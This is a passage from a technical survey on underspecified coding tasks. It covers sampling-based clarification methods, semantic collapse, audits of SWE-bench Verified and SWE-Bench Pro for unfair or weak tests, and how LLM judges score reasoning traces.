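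For a request to "sort a list of elements", this produced only one question, about whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that questions users about every request, asked five questions, including which programming language the user preferred, although the request already contained a line of Python.

With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten experienced Python users answered them, and pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see test cases showing the expected results, so they may have given more exact answers than ordinary users would. Pass@1 rose by a similar amount, from 51.5% to 60.2%, on an extended version of MBPP that has about 100 tests per task instead of a few.

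Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, uses the groups to repair the description without user input. It samples 20 programs and checks each group against the worked examples in the description. If any groups pass all the examples, SpecFix selects the largest of them. If none does, the model corrects a program from the largest group until it passes. SpecFix then gives the model the selected and rejected programs, and the model changes the description as little as possible so that only the selected behaviour fits. SpecFix samples again from the new wording to check whether the programs agree more with each other and with the examples, and it can repeat the process up to three times. For the vowel task, adding the word "Additionally" made every program perform both operations.

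Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed 23.9% of the descriptions and raised pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points overall. Most of the gain seems to come from matching the worked examples. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, this step alone improved pass@1 by 4.2%, reducing disagreement alone improved it by 0.9%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%.

On the network task from the first section, all 20 programs made the same wrong guess, so they formed a single group and clustering alone would not have revealed the misreading. SpecFix detected it only because the programs failed the worked example. Without examples, SpecFix favours the largest group, so it rewrites the description to match the model's most common guess.

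### When every program makes the same guess

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested how often all the sampled programs behave alike although the task allows other readings. They call this semantic collapse. It is benign if the shared behaviour is the intended one and detrimental if it is not, but the programs alone don't show which it is. In one MBPP task, a function has to return the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest integer. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and a word, they would return 4.5 instead of 3.

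The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The tasks included Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 MBPP+ problems. Richter and Papadakis added underspecified versions of 164 HumanEval+ problems and of 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after January 1, 2025. In the main experiments, they compared programs on the benchmarks' own test inputs because model-written inputs might be too weak to reveal differences.

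The algorithm draws programs one at a time. It keeps the first as a reference and runs each new one on the same inputs. If any output differs, it stops and reports that the task has not collapsed. If all $k$ programs match, it reports a collapse. It therefore needs only three samples when the third program is the first to differ, but always needs all $k$ when the task has collapsed.

The table shows the share of underspecified tasks on which every program behaved alike, first with 10 samples and then with 25.

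| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8% / 52.6% | 50.3% / 43.9% | 73.0% / 23.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1% / 59.5% | 56.1% / 48.4% | 50.3% / 43.4% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6% / 61.6% | 57.1% / 50.3% | 57.4% / 50.0% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% / 82.3% | 76.2% / 70.1% | 89.6% / 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% / 43.4% | 53.3% / 48.4% | 44.5% / 43.4% |

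With ten samples per task, all the programs behaved the same way on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, so clustering detected between 27% and 50% of these tasks. The HumanEval figures look worse, but HumanEval's task descriptions include worked examples that may supply some of the missing details. In the published data, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B have identical pass rates on the incomplete tasks at all four sample sizes. This may be a copying error, but Claude's results alone would also support the conclusion that clustering has low recall.

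Many of these shared guesses were wrong. On between 23% and 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, all the sampled programs behaved the same way and failed the tests, compared with 10% to 11% of the original tasks (elsewhere the paper puts the upper figure at 16%). For GPT-4.1-mini, this happened on 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, 32.3% of the incomplete ones and 49.7% of the contradictory ones. Dividing these shares by the collapse rates in the table, we find that when all ten programs agreed, they were wrong on about 46% of the ambiguous tasks, 58% of the incomplete ones and 87% of the contradictory ones.

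"Wrong" here means that the programs failed the hidden tests. As Mitsui points out, an open decision may have no correct answer until a person supplies one, and both options may be sensible. This matters most for the contradictory tasks, where the tests check for the original behaviour although the description also requires something incompatible with it. But a user who wanted the other behaviour would still get the wrong program without warning.

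On LiveCodeBench, between 18% and 32% of the original problems already produced a single wrong behaviour, and making them underspecified hardly changed the rate. These are difficult competition problems, so the models probably repeated the same mistake whether or not the description was clear.

Underspecification made two random programs 2.79 times as likely, on average, to differ on a random test input. However, the increase was concentrated in some of the tasks, and in the others disagreement did not reveal the ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary question answering. Uncertainty scores for Gemma-3-12b were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered incorrectly, because the model could settle on one interpretation and repeat it.

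### How many samples would be enough?

Suppose that a model has probability $\varepsilon$ of writing a program that behaves differently from the group seen so far. The chance that $k$ independent samples all miss the difference is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. If we want this chance to be at most $\delta$, we need

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

Richter and Papadakis take this bound from *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025). At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), ten samples give $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$. Ten identical programs therefore rule out only alternatives that the model would produce more than about 26% of the time. A reading that the model adopts one time in ten has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of not appearing in ten samples.

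The costs in the table are Richter and Papadakis's estimates for running all 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Identical programs | Alternatives ruled out at 95% confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More likely than 45% | $6.52 |
| 10 | More likely than 26% | $13.04 |
| 25 | More likely than 11% | $32.60 |
| 299 | More likely than 1% | About $391 |

The bound covers only programs that this model would write. If the model never writes a program that deletes every copy of a repeated number when asked to "remove duplicate occurrences", no number of samples will reveal that interpretation, even though a user may have meant it.

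Drawing more samples helps somewhat. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original tasks, going from 10 to 25 samples lowered the rate of detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5% on MBPP and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, also lowers the rate without requiring more samples. With ten samples, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench.

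Valentin and colleagues found an even larger effect when they used disagreement to detect errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, ten programs sampled at temperature 1.0 disagreed on 80.5% of the tasks where some program was wrong. Fifty programs at temperature 0.6 disagreed on 81.1% of them, at almost five times the cost. But a higher temperature can also produce more bugs, so it may add disagreement unrelated to the description.

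### Questions about the wrong difference

Even when the programs disagree, the resulting question may not address what matters. Richter and Papadakis simulated clarification dialogues in the style of ClarifyGPT, with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and another language model as a user who knew the intended program. In each turn, the programmer model sampled programs and asked a question if they behaved differently. The dialogue ended when all the programs behaved alike.

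| Tasks | Pass rate before / after dialogue | Pass rate on originals | One wrong behaviour before any question / after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% / 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% / 37.3% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% / 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% / 42.1% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% / 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% / 76.5% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% / 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% / 13.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% / 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% / 48.4% |

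The dialogues improved results on every set of tasks, but on MBPP the results remained far below those obtained with the original descriptions. Part of this gap comes from tasks that never triggered a question because all the programs were based on the same wrong guess.

Much of the increase in the last column follows from the set-up. A dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so every task that ends badly must end with one wrong behaviour. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share eventually reaches 48.7%, which is what remains after the 51.3% that pass. The questions often removed the disagreement but left the mistake in place, and they did not turn large numbers of correct programs into wrong ones.

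This can happen because the questions cover only differences among the model's own programs. Suppose that every program for the duplicates task keeps the first copy of each number, but some return an empty list when given no numbers and others return nothing. The model will ask about empty lists. After the user answers, all the programs agree, but they still return [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] to a user who wanted [1, 3, 5].

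A question can also have little to do with the groups it came from. Jia and colleagues adapted ClarifyGPT to answer its own questions from the worked examples. It asked five questions about the vowel task. Four were irrelevant to the two readings, and the fifth was relevant but received an inconclusive answer. None of the programs written afterwards passed.

This problem persists with newer models. Fang and colleagues also ran ClarifyGPT on the four models from the CONTRA experiments. On average, it asked more of the needed questions than the plain prompt did (28.3% versus 19.3%), but a smaller share of its questions were needed (16.6% versus 41.6%). With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it asked only 17.7% of the needed questions, compared with 31.8% for the plain prompt.

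### Programs also disagree about clear tasks

Many of the unnecessary questions probably arise because programs differ for reasons other than ambiguity. A model is more likely to make mistakes on a hard task, and two programs with different bugs usually give different outputs. ClarifyGPT then treats the bugs as different interpretations of the description.

Yang and colleagues compared models with each other on Orchid, and also compared five programs that the same model wrote for each description. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of program pairs that conflicted rose from 6.8% on the original descriptions to 17.5% on the ambiguous versions for DeepSeek-V3, and from 14.1% to 28.3% for GPT-4. Ambiguity thus roughly doubled the disagreement, but there was already some on the originals, and some of those may be unclear too.

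When tasks are too hard for a model, that difficulty can hide the effect of ambiguity on disagreement. On the BigCodeBench tasks that people had checked, 50.1% of pairs of CodeLlama's programs conflicted on the original tasks and 47.6% on the ambiguous versions. CodeLlama solved only 6.2% of the originals, so most of its programs were wrong even without the added ambiguity. Disagreement also varies between models and benchmarks. GPT-4's programs conflicted more often on the original BigCodeBench tasks (22.8%) than DeepSeek-V3's did on the ambiguous HumanEval tasks. A disagreement threshold that suits one model and set of tasks may therefore be useless for another.

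Valentin and colleagues treat disagreement as evidence of error instead. They assume that each task has exactly one correct function. If two programs give different outputs on an input, at least one of them must then be wrong. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the probability that a sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input, and $\mathcal{I}$ the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs. Two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

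$$\mathcal{I} \le \mathcal{E} + \mathcal{E} = 2\mathcal{E}.$$

When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, so if programs disagree 20% of the time, the error rate must be at least 10%. By this reasoning, disagreement gives no false positives when used to detect errors, but it misses about a third of the tasks that have them. Across 16 models, with ten programs per task, programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks that had any errors. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was still 19%, compared with 30% overall.

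The inequality also holds for an underspecified task if we count only the intended program as correct. But it does not distinguish a program with a bug from one that follows a different reasonable reading. The sizes of the groups do not reliably distinguish them either. In the vowel task, only 10% of the programs followed the intended reading, although we might expect an ambiguity to split the programs more evenly and a bug to affect only a few.

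### Making better use of disagreement

When sampled programs disagree, the user can compare their outputs on a concrete input. Most people can say whether [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] should become [1, 3, 5] or [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], even if they would not have noticed that "remove duplicate occurrences" was ambiguous. If an output makes no sense under any reading, they can recognise it as a bug.

Having the model write formal logic instead of programs may expose more differences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates each requirement into formal logic five times and uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to check whether the translations are equivalent. It flagged 12 of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. One recurring problem was that neighbouring rules covered flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", leaving it unclear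 which rule applies at exactly 200. Comparing programs on a handful of inputs could easily miss that value. Some of the 12 flags might still come from translation mistakes, just as differences between programs can come from bugs.

Sampling from more than one model can make programs less likely to share the same mistake. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled six programs per problem from each of two small models and examined the problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. The figure fell to 6% when three programs came from each model. These were easy LiveCodeBench problems with one intended behaviour, so the result concerns errors rather than ambiguity. Mixing models would help reveal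 ambiguity only where the models tend to interpret the task differently.

Mitsui prompts a model to write programs that should disagree, instead of waiting for a disagreement to appear. The model lists the points that the description leaves open, then writes two throwaway programs for each point that are meant to differ only there. Running both programs shows whether a proposed input makes their results differ, and the user chooses between the two results. This resembles the check in CONTRA, and a model's tendency to always choose the same reading matters less because the instructions require both. The procedure found an input that separated the programs for 92.5% of the 40 tasks with a planted open decision. After further checks, it gave a usable test of the intended decision for 85% of the tasks with one model and 90% with the other.

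The model still has to identify the right point. Mitsui had a model review ten of the descriptions three times each, and the model named the planted decision in all 30 reviews. But the reviews listed a median of seven points, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision, so a user would have to sort through several others to find it.

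## Can audits find underspecified tasks in coding benchmarks?

People who audit a benchmark can find underspecified tasks more easily than a model can, because they can read the hidden tests, while the model has to think of other possible readings from the description alone. If a test requires something that the description neither states nor implies, the description is underspecified, and the test shows which detail is missing.

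One such task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The maintainers decided to phase out the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they settled on in a discussion the model cannot see. A solution that made the setting work or worded the warning differently would fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls this task nearly impossible for an agent to solve.

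Tests can also require a particular function name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another task, the original code change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

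### Strict tests and weak tests

Tests can also be too weak and accept wrong programs. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the music server Navidrome. The task is to add a database column that stores each album's image files. The only graded test checks that the program detects an image when it scans a folder. One model's solution passed although it never created the column.

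Overly strict tests lower a model's score and weak tests raise it, so the two faults can partly cancel out in the total. Detecting them also requires different evidence. A single wrong program that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a failing program doesn't by itself prove that a test is too strict, because the program may be wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that someone has to compare the program with an informally worded description to find out.

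Comparing the program with the original fix does not settle the question either. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches (code changes) were written differently from the developers' own. A patch that behaves differently may also be acceptable if the description does not specify that behaviour.

### What human screening missed

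In the 2024 screening, OpenAI and 93 Python developers examined 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues whose tests come from the original fixes. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was underspecified, and again on whether the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had potentially unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

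These percentages probably overstate the problem, as OpenAI acknowledges, because an objection from any one of the three developers was enough to remove a task. If each developer independently objected to 10% of the good tasks, the rule would discard $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, of them.

Even so, many bad tasks remained. In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. OpenAI summarises all 59.4% as tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, although the first two categories add up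 to 54.3%.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't pick may contain more.

A model's success does not show that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning trace included the idea that a particular version of the software might have added this parameter. The model had probably learned the missing detail from release notes in its training data.

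### How LLM auditors work

An LLM auditor makes the same comparison between description and tests for much less money. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses one agent to download a benchmark and locate each task's files, since every benchmark stores them differently. The system then records each problem, the files that provide evidence of it, and how it would distort the results. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model check all the parts of a task against each other, with the option of adding agents' attempted solutions as evidence. Their audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

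Attempted solutions help auditors because a strong agent may write a sensible program that nobody had thought of. If the program fails the tests, an auditor can check whether the agent made a mistake or the task is at fault. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports how OpenAI used this approach on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter read the descriptions, tests and attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then studied each flagged task inside its code repository, where nearby code often settles a detail that the description leaves out. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken.

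Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and formed their own judgment before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%), so the agents were somewhat more cautious than the engineers. But the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. The totals also include tasks with weak tests or misleading descriptions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had made five months earlier.

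### Measuring an auditor's errors

Aggarwal and Hu's November 2026 study gives the clearest error rates, because it looks only for strict tests and checks its auditors on tasks with known answers. The auditors are two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which each get a task's description and tests but not its repository or original fix. They must imagine competent developers who each write a correct fix from the description, and decide whether every such fix would pass the tests. The models list what the tests require and mark each requirement as stated, settled by convention, or open. For every open requirement, they describe a reasonable fix that would violate it.

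Each model then gives a score from 1 to 4. A 3 means the tests accept only one of several valid visible results, such as an exact message. A 4 means they depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, such as the name of an internal function. The method flags a task only if both models give it at least a 3.

To check the method, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks that people had already judged. The bad tasks were those that all three of OpenAI's annotators considered unfair, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The good tasks were Verified tasks that all three annotators approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents solved, using different code from one another. The table shows how often the models flagged tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had not used to develop the prompt.

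| Judge | Unfair tasks excluded by OpenAI (67) | Repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks (45) | Good tasks (94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 89% | 18% |
| Both must agree | 97% | 78% | 4% |

Overall recall was 89%. Claude alone achieved the same rates as the two models together. The four false alarms are debatable, because in each one the models had named a real choice that the description leaves open, such as the order of a list, but nearly all agents happened to choose what the tests expected.

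Aggarwal and Hu do not report precision, but we can estimate it. The method flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23.4%. If a share $\pi$ of the tasks really has strict tests and the error rates above apply, then

$$0.234 = 0.893\,\pi + 0.043\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi \approx 0.225,$$

and the precision is $0.893 \times 0.225 / 0.234$, or about 86%. The false-alarm rate comes from only 94 tasks, however, and its 95% confidence interval reaches 10%, which would lower the precision to about 64%. It could be lower still, because the check used clear cases and borderline tasks are harder to judge.

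The recall may also be too high, since any flag on a bad task counts as a success even if the model gave the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of auditors, which found that counting this way can overstate recall by up to 54 percentage points.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the method flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%). That benchmark has no known good tasks, so the false alarm rate can't be measured. A flag does not mean that a programmer should have asked a question. Most of the flagged Verified tasks (78 of 117) scored 3, which covers details such as exact wording or order. Many users would accept any reasonable choice on these details, so the fault lies in the test, not the request.

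### Checking the verdicts by running code

The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The gap remains among tasks with similar difficulty ratings. Of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, agents solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest. But flagged tasks might still be harder in some way that the ratings don't capture.

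Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then reran old solutions that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. A loosened test still had to fail on the unrepaired program and pass on the original fix. Of 2,186 failed solutions to flagged tasks, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Loosening any test will let some wrong solutions pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Of 417 solutions that had failed these tests, 29% passed the looser versions, and most of those came from only five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the solutions to these five tasks and found that, in four of the tasks, they fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The original tests had therefore correctly rejected them. The large difference between 61% and 29% supports the flags but does not prove that all 1,331 solutions are correct.

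In one task, users wanted the code checker pylint to store its data in a standard location, and the issue named the folder `~/.local/share`. The hidden test required a different folder. None of the top 30 agents passed the original test, and all 30 passed a loosened version. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody had asked for. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so this check is not fully independent of the verdicts it is meant to confirm.

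### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had people check the auditors' flags and then repair the tasks. In the main audit, an LLM agent compared each description with its tests and original fix, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. A second audit ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, and an LLM judge attributed each failure to the model or to the task. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the main audit had missed.

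In one of these tasks, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The description told it to fall back on the name of the application's folder, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the original fix removes the ".app" ending. The repaired description says to remove the ending, and all five systems in the comparison then solved the task.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags and repairing tasks. They rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks, so at most 78% had a confirmed defect of any kind. More than half of the rejections concerned claims that the description gave away the solution.

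The final version changes or removes 480 of the 731 tasks, but most of those were not underspecified. For 247 tasks, the main problem was the grading software or its environment. Only 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, were changed or removed mainly because the tests required something unstated. At most 47 of these came from the two audits. The other 94 came from a final review of the whole set after the audits. This suggests the audits had a recall of about one third, although the reviewers may also have spelled out some details that a careful programmer could have inferred.

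The 19% is well below the 35% that Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged in the same benchmark. Part of the difference arises because Dan and colleagues list each task only under its main defect. The standards also differ, since Aggarwal and Hu prompt their judges to flag a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice that the tests require.

Dan and colleagues also tested each repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, write a program from the new description. They kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the description contains enough information, but it does not show that every valid program would pass, because another engineer might read the description differently.

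### When most models skip a requirement

TestJack was built to find weak tests, but it also detects underspecified descriptions. For each solution that passed a benchmark's tests, an agent lists the requirements in the description and writes new tests for those the solution may violate. TestJack keeps a test only if the original fix passes it, and a second agent rejects tests that require more than the description does. Across five benchmarks, 34.4% of 4,487 passing solutions failed at least one of the remaining tests.

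Some of these failures concern requirements that the description only implies. Yao and colleagues let the models' own behaviour decide whether such a requirement is fair. A model "skips" requirement $q$ if most of its passing solutions fail the new test for $q$. The rule then uses the fraction

$$\rho(q) = \frac{\text{number of models that skip } q}{\text{number of models with a passing solution}}.$$

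If the description states $q$, TestJack counts every solution that fails the test as wrong. If the description omits $q$ and $\rho(q) \le 1/2$, TestJack treats $q$ as inferable and still counts the failures as errors. If the description omits $q$ and $\rho(q) > 1/2$, TestJack classifies $q$ as ambiguous and attributes the failures to the description. With six models, this happens when at least four skip the requirement.

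By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark written from scratch, have underspecified descriptions. One task, about a text window that scrolls to new entries, introduces a flag called `is_following_end` without defining it. All 30 solutions set the flag to true whenever the window is at the end, but the original solution also requires automatic scrolling to be switched on. Both readings fit the description, so the rule seems to have classified this task correctly.

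But the rule can fail in two ways. Models may all misread a clear requirement, as in the semantic collapse that Richter and Papadakis studied, and TestJack would then label the requirement ambiguous. Models may also understand a requirement but not implement it, because test-based training doesn't reward behaviour that no test checks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Shared habits can also hide a real ambiguity. The ten programmers in the first section, for example, all keep the first copy of each number. If the original solution and five of six models did the same, the rule would count the sixth model's [1, 3, 5] as an error.

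Yao and colleagues examine two of the 29 tasks in detail but do not compare the full list with human judgments, so the list's precision and recall are unknown. The 49.2% precision they report comes from comparing which solutions a cheaper version of TestJack and the full version judge to be wrong.

The 29 tasks also differ from those in the other audits. TestJack assumes that the official tests never demand more than the description does, so it cannot find tasks like the scikit-learn one. The gaps it finds are in behaviour that no official test checks, so they do not affect DeepSWE's published scores. They would matter if someone added stricter tests.

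### What a repair gives away

Adding the missing detail to a task's description can fix the underspecification, but it may also give away part of what the benchmark is supposed to test. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures this trade-off on 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests and solutions share newly introduced names. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each task once with different amounts of extra information.

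| Information added to the description | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Names | 22.1% |
| Declarations (names, types, file locations and how to call each function) | 29.4% |
| Names and descriptions of behaviour | 42.6% |
| Declarations and descriptions of behaviour | 72.1% |

A declaration tells the programmer what to call a function and which inputs it takes. In a task about detecting a computer's language settings, the fuller description also gave the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and was thirteen times as long. An LLM judge rated names and declarations as disclosing none of the solution, but descriptions of behaviour as disclosing a good deal of it. The jump to 72.1% therefore probably reflects easier tasks as well as fairer ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a separate comparison that presented the hints differently, adding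 behaviour to the declarations did not help this model (27.9% compared with 29.4%).

Declarations repair only gaps in naming. A programmer could not learn from them to remove ".app", or whether to keep the first copy of a repeated number. For gaps like these, Dan and colleagues require the description to include any new behaviour that the tests check, but not how the original fix produces it. One description originally specified which block of code to edit, and now specifies only which error the user should receive. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the original fix was written, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution.

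Loosening the test avoids this problem but may accept wrong programs, as the pylint example shows. A benchmark can also leave the task underspecified and let the agent ask about the missing information, as Ambig-SWE does. Only this option still tests whether a model notices that something is missing.

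## Do automated judges penalise overconfident reasoning about underspecified tasks?

A model's reasoning trace, the written steps it produces before its final answer, can show whether the model noticed that a task was open to interpretation. In the duplicates task, a model might mention both readings in its trace and choose between them, or it might keep the first copy of each number without mentioning the other reading. If both traces lead to the same program, the test results will be the same. An LLM judge that reads the traces could give a lower score to reasoning that treats a guess as a fact.

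The most direct evidence comes from CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 reasoning traces on coding tasks. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to study three existing evaluators and found that these evaluators often gave high scores to overconfident reasoning. They then built an evaluator, VERA, that subtracts points for overconfidence. The subtraction improved the results only a little, but the benchmark is not well suited to testing it because its labels record whether the reasoning was correct, not whether it was suitably uncertain.

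### What the labels measure

CodeRQ-Bench combines four datasets, in which people labelled each trace correct or incorrect.

| Dataset | Task | Model that wrote the traces | Correct / incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | Write a function from an open-source project | DeepSeek-R1 | 70 / 160 |
| SWEbench-RE | Add a feature requested in a software issue | DeepSeek-R1 | 21 / 90 |
| ClassEval-RE | Summarise what a piece of code does | GPT-4o | 112 / 27 |
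| DebugBench-RE | Decide whether a piece of code has a bug | GPT-4o | 153 / 99 |

Three experts independently labelled the summaries and bug reports for Li and colleagues, then discussed the roughly 4% of cases on which they disagreed.

Underspecification matters most in the two datasets where the model writes code. Their labels come from *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose annotators could see the reference solution and the error messages from running the model's program. In CoderEval-RE, the annotators labelled all 70 traces that led to a passing program as correct and all 160 that led to a failing one as incorrect, so an evaluator that does well on this dataset is predicting whether the program will pass. In SWEbench-RE, they accepted the seven traces whose programs passed and another 14 whose programs failed.

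This is a problem when the task has several readings. Zhang and colleagues describe a function that should remove the separator at the end of a file path. The description leaves unclear whether to remove one or both separators from a path such as `c//`. The model's reasoning removed both, but the tests required removing only one. If the tests had required removing both, the same reasoning would have been correct. A program would also fail if the trace discussed both possibilities and chose the wrong one, but it would pass if the trace guessed correctly without mentioning the ambiguity.

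Such cases are common in this data. Of the causes Zhang and colleagues assigned to DeepSeek-R1's faulty reasoning, 60.5% on CoderEval and 41.3% on SWE-bench were faults in the task description. On CoderEval, about a third of these faults were unclear descriptions of the data or the function's behaviour. The rest were missing context, such as the name of another function the program had to call.

The rules for DebugBench-RE come closer to penalising overconfidence, because they forbid reasoning that relies on unstated assumptions about the specification, the libraries or the inputs. But another rule requires "a single, unambiguous verdict". Whether a program has a bug can depend on what it was supposed to do, yet an annotator following this rule would have to reject a trace that concluded "this is a bug only if the list may be empty."

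### Why three evaluators gave the wrong scores

Li and colleagues examined three evaluators that other researchers had developed for problems such as arithmetic and common-sense questions:

- ReCEval splits each reasoning step into small claims and uses a model trained on ordinary text to check whether they follow from one another. It also measures how much each step contributes to the answer. The weakest step determines the score.
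- SocREval has GPT-4 answer the task itself, analyse the trace and then grade it from 1 to 5.
- CaSE has GPT-4 check whether each step is relevant to the task and coherent with the steps before it, without showing it the later steps.

None of the three includes a step to check whether the task has more than one reading. Li and colleagues counted any score at or above the midpoint of an evaluator's range as high, and found 1,069 disagreements with the human labels. In 709 of them, which they call missed errors, incorrect reasoning received a high score. The other 360 were false alarms, in which correct reasoning received a low score.

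The scores had little to do with correctness. If all three evaluators scored all 732 traces, they gave high scores in 709 of 1,128 evaluations of incorrect traces (63%) and 708 of 1,068 evaluations of correct ones (66%).

Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 each trace, its label and the evaluator's intermediate outputs, and asked it to explain what had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 reduced each explanation to a few short tags and then helped group them into five categories. A disagreement can belong to more than one category.

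| Limitation | What goes wrong | Missed errors / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-ungrounded assessment | The evaluator does not check claims about code against documentation or other sources | 85.4% / 14.6% |
| Ambiguity assessment deficit | The evaluator does not recognise an ambiguous task or judge how the reasoning handles it | 77.4% / 22.6% |
| Score aggregation failure | The evaluator combines its scores for single steps badly | 24.7% / 75.3% |
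| Self-generated reference bias | The evaluator compares the reasoning with its own answer | 97.3% / 2.7% |
| Code-unaware assessment | The evaluator misunderstands statements about code | 9.0% / 91.0% |

The example for the ambiguity deficit concerns options for R, a programming language for statistics. The task didn't specify which settings were wanted, and the reasoning relied on invented ones as if they had been given. It still scored 3 out of 3 on CaSE and 4 out of 5 on SocREval. CaSE's method allows this because invented settings can be relevant to the task and consistent with every earlier step.

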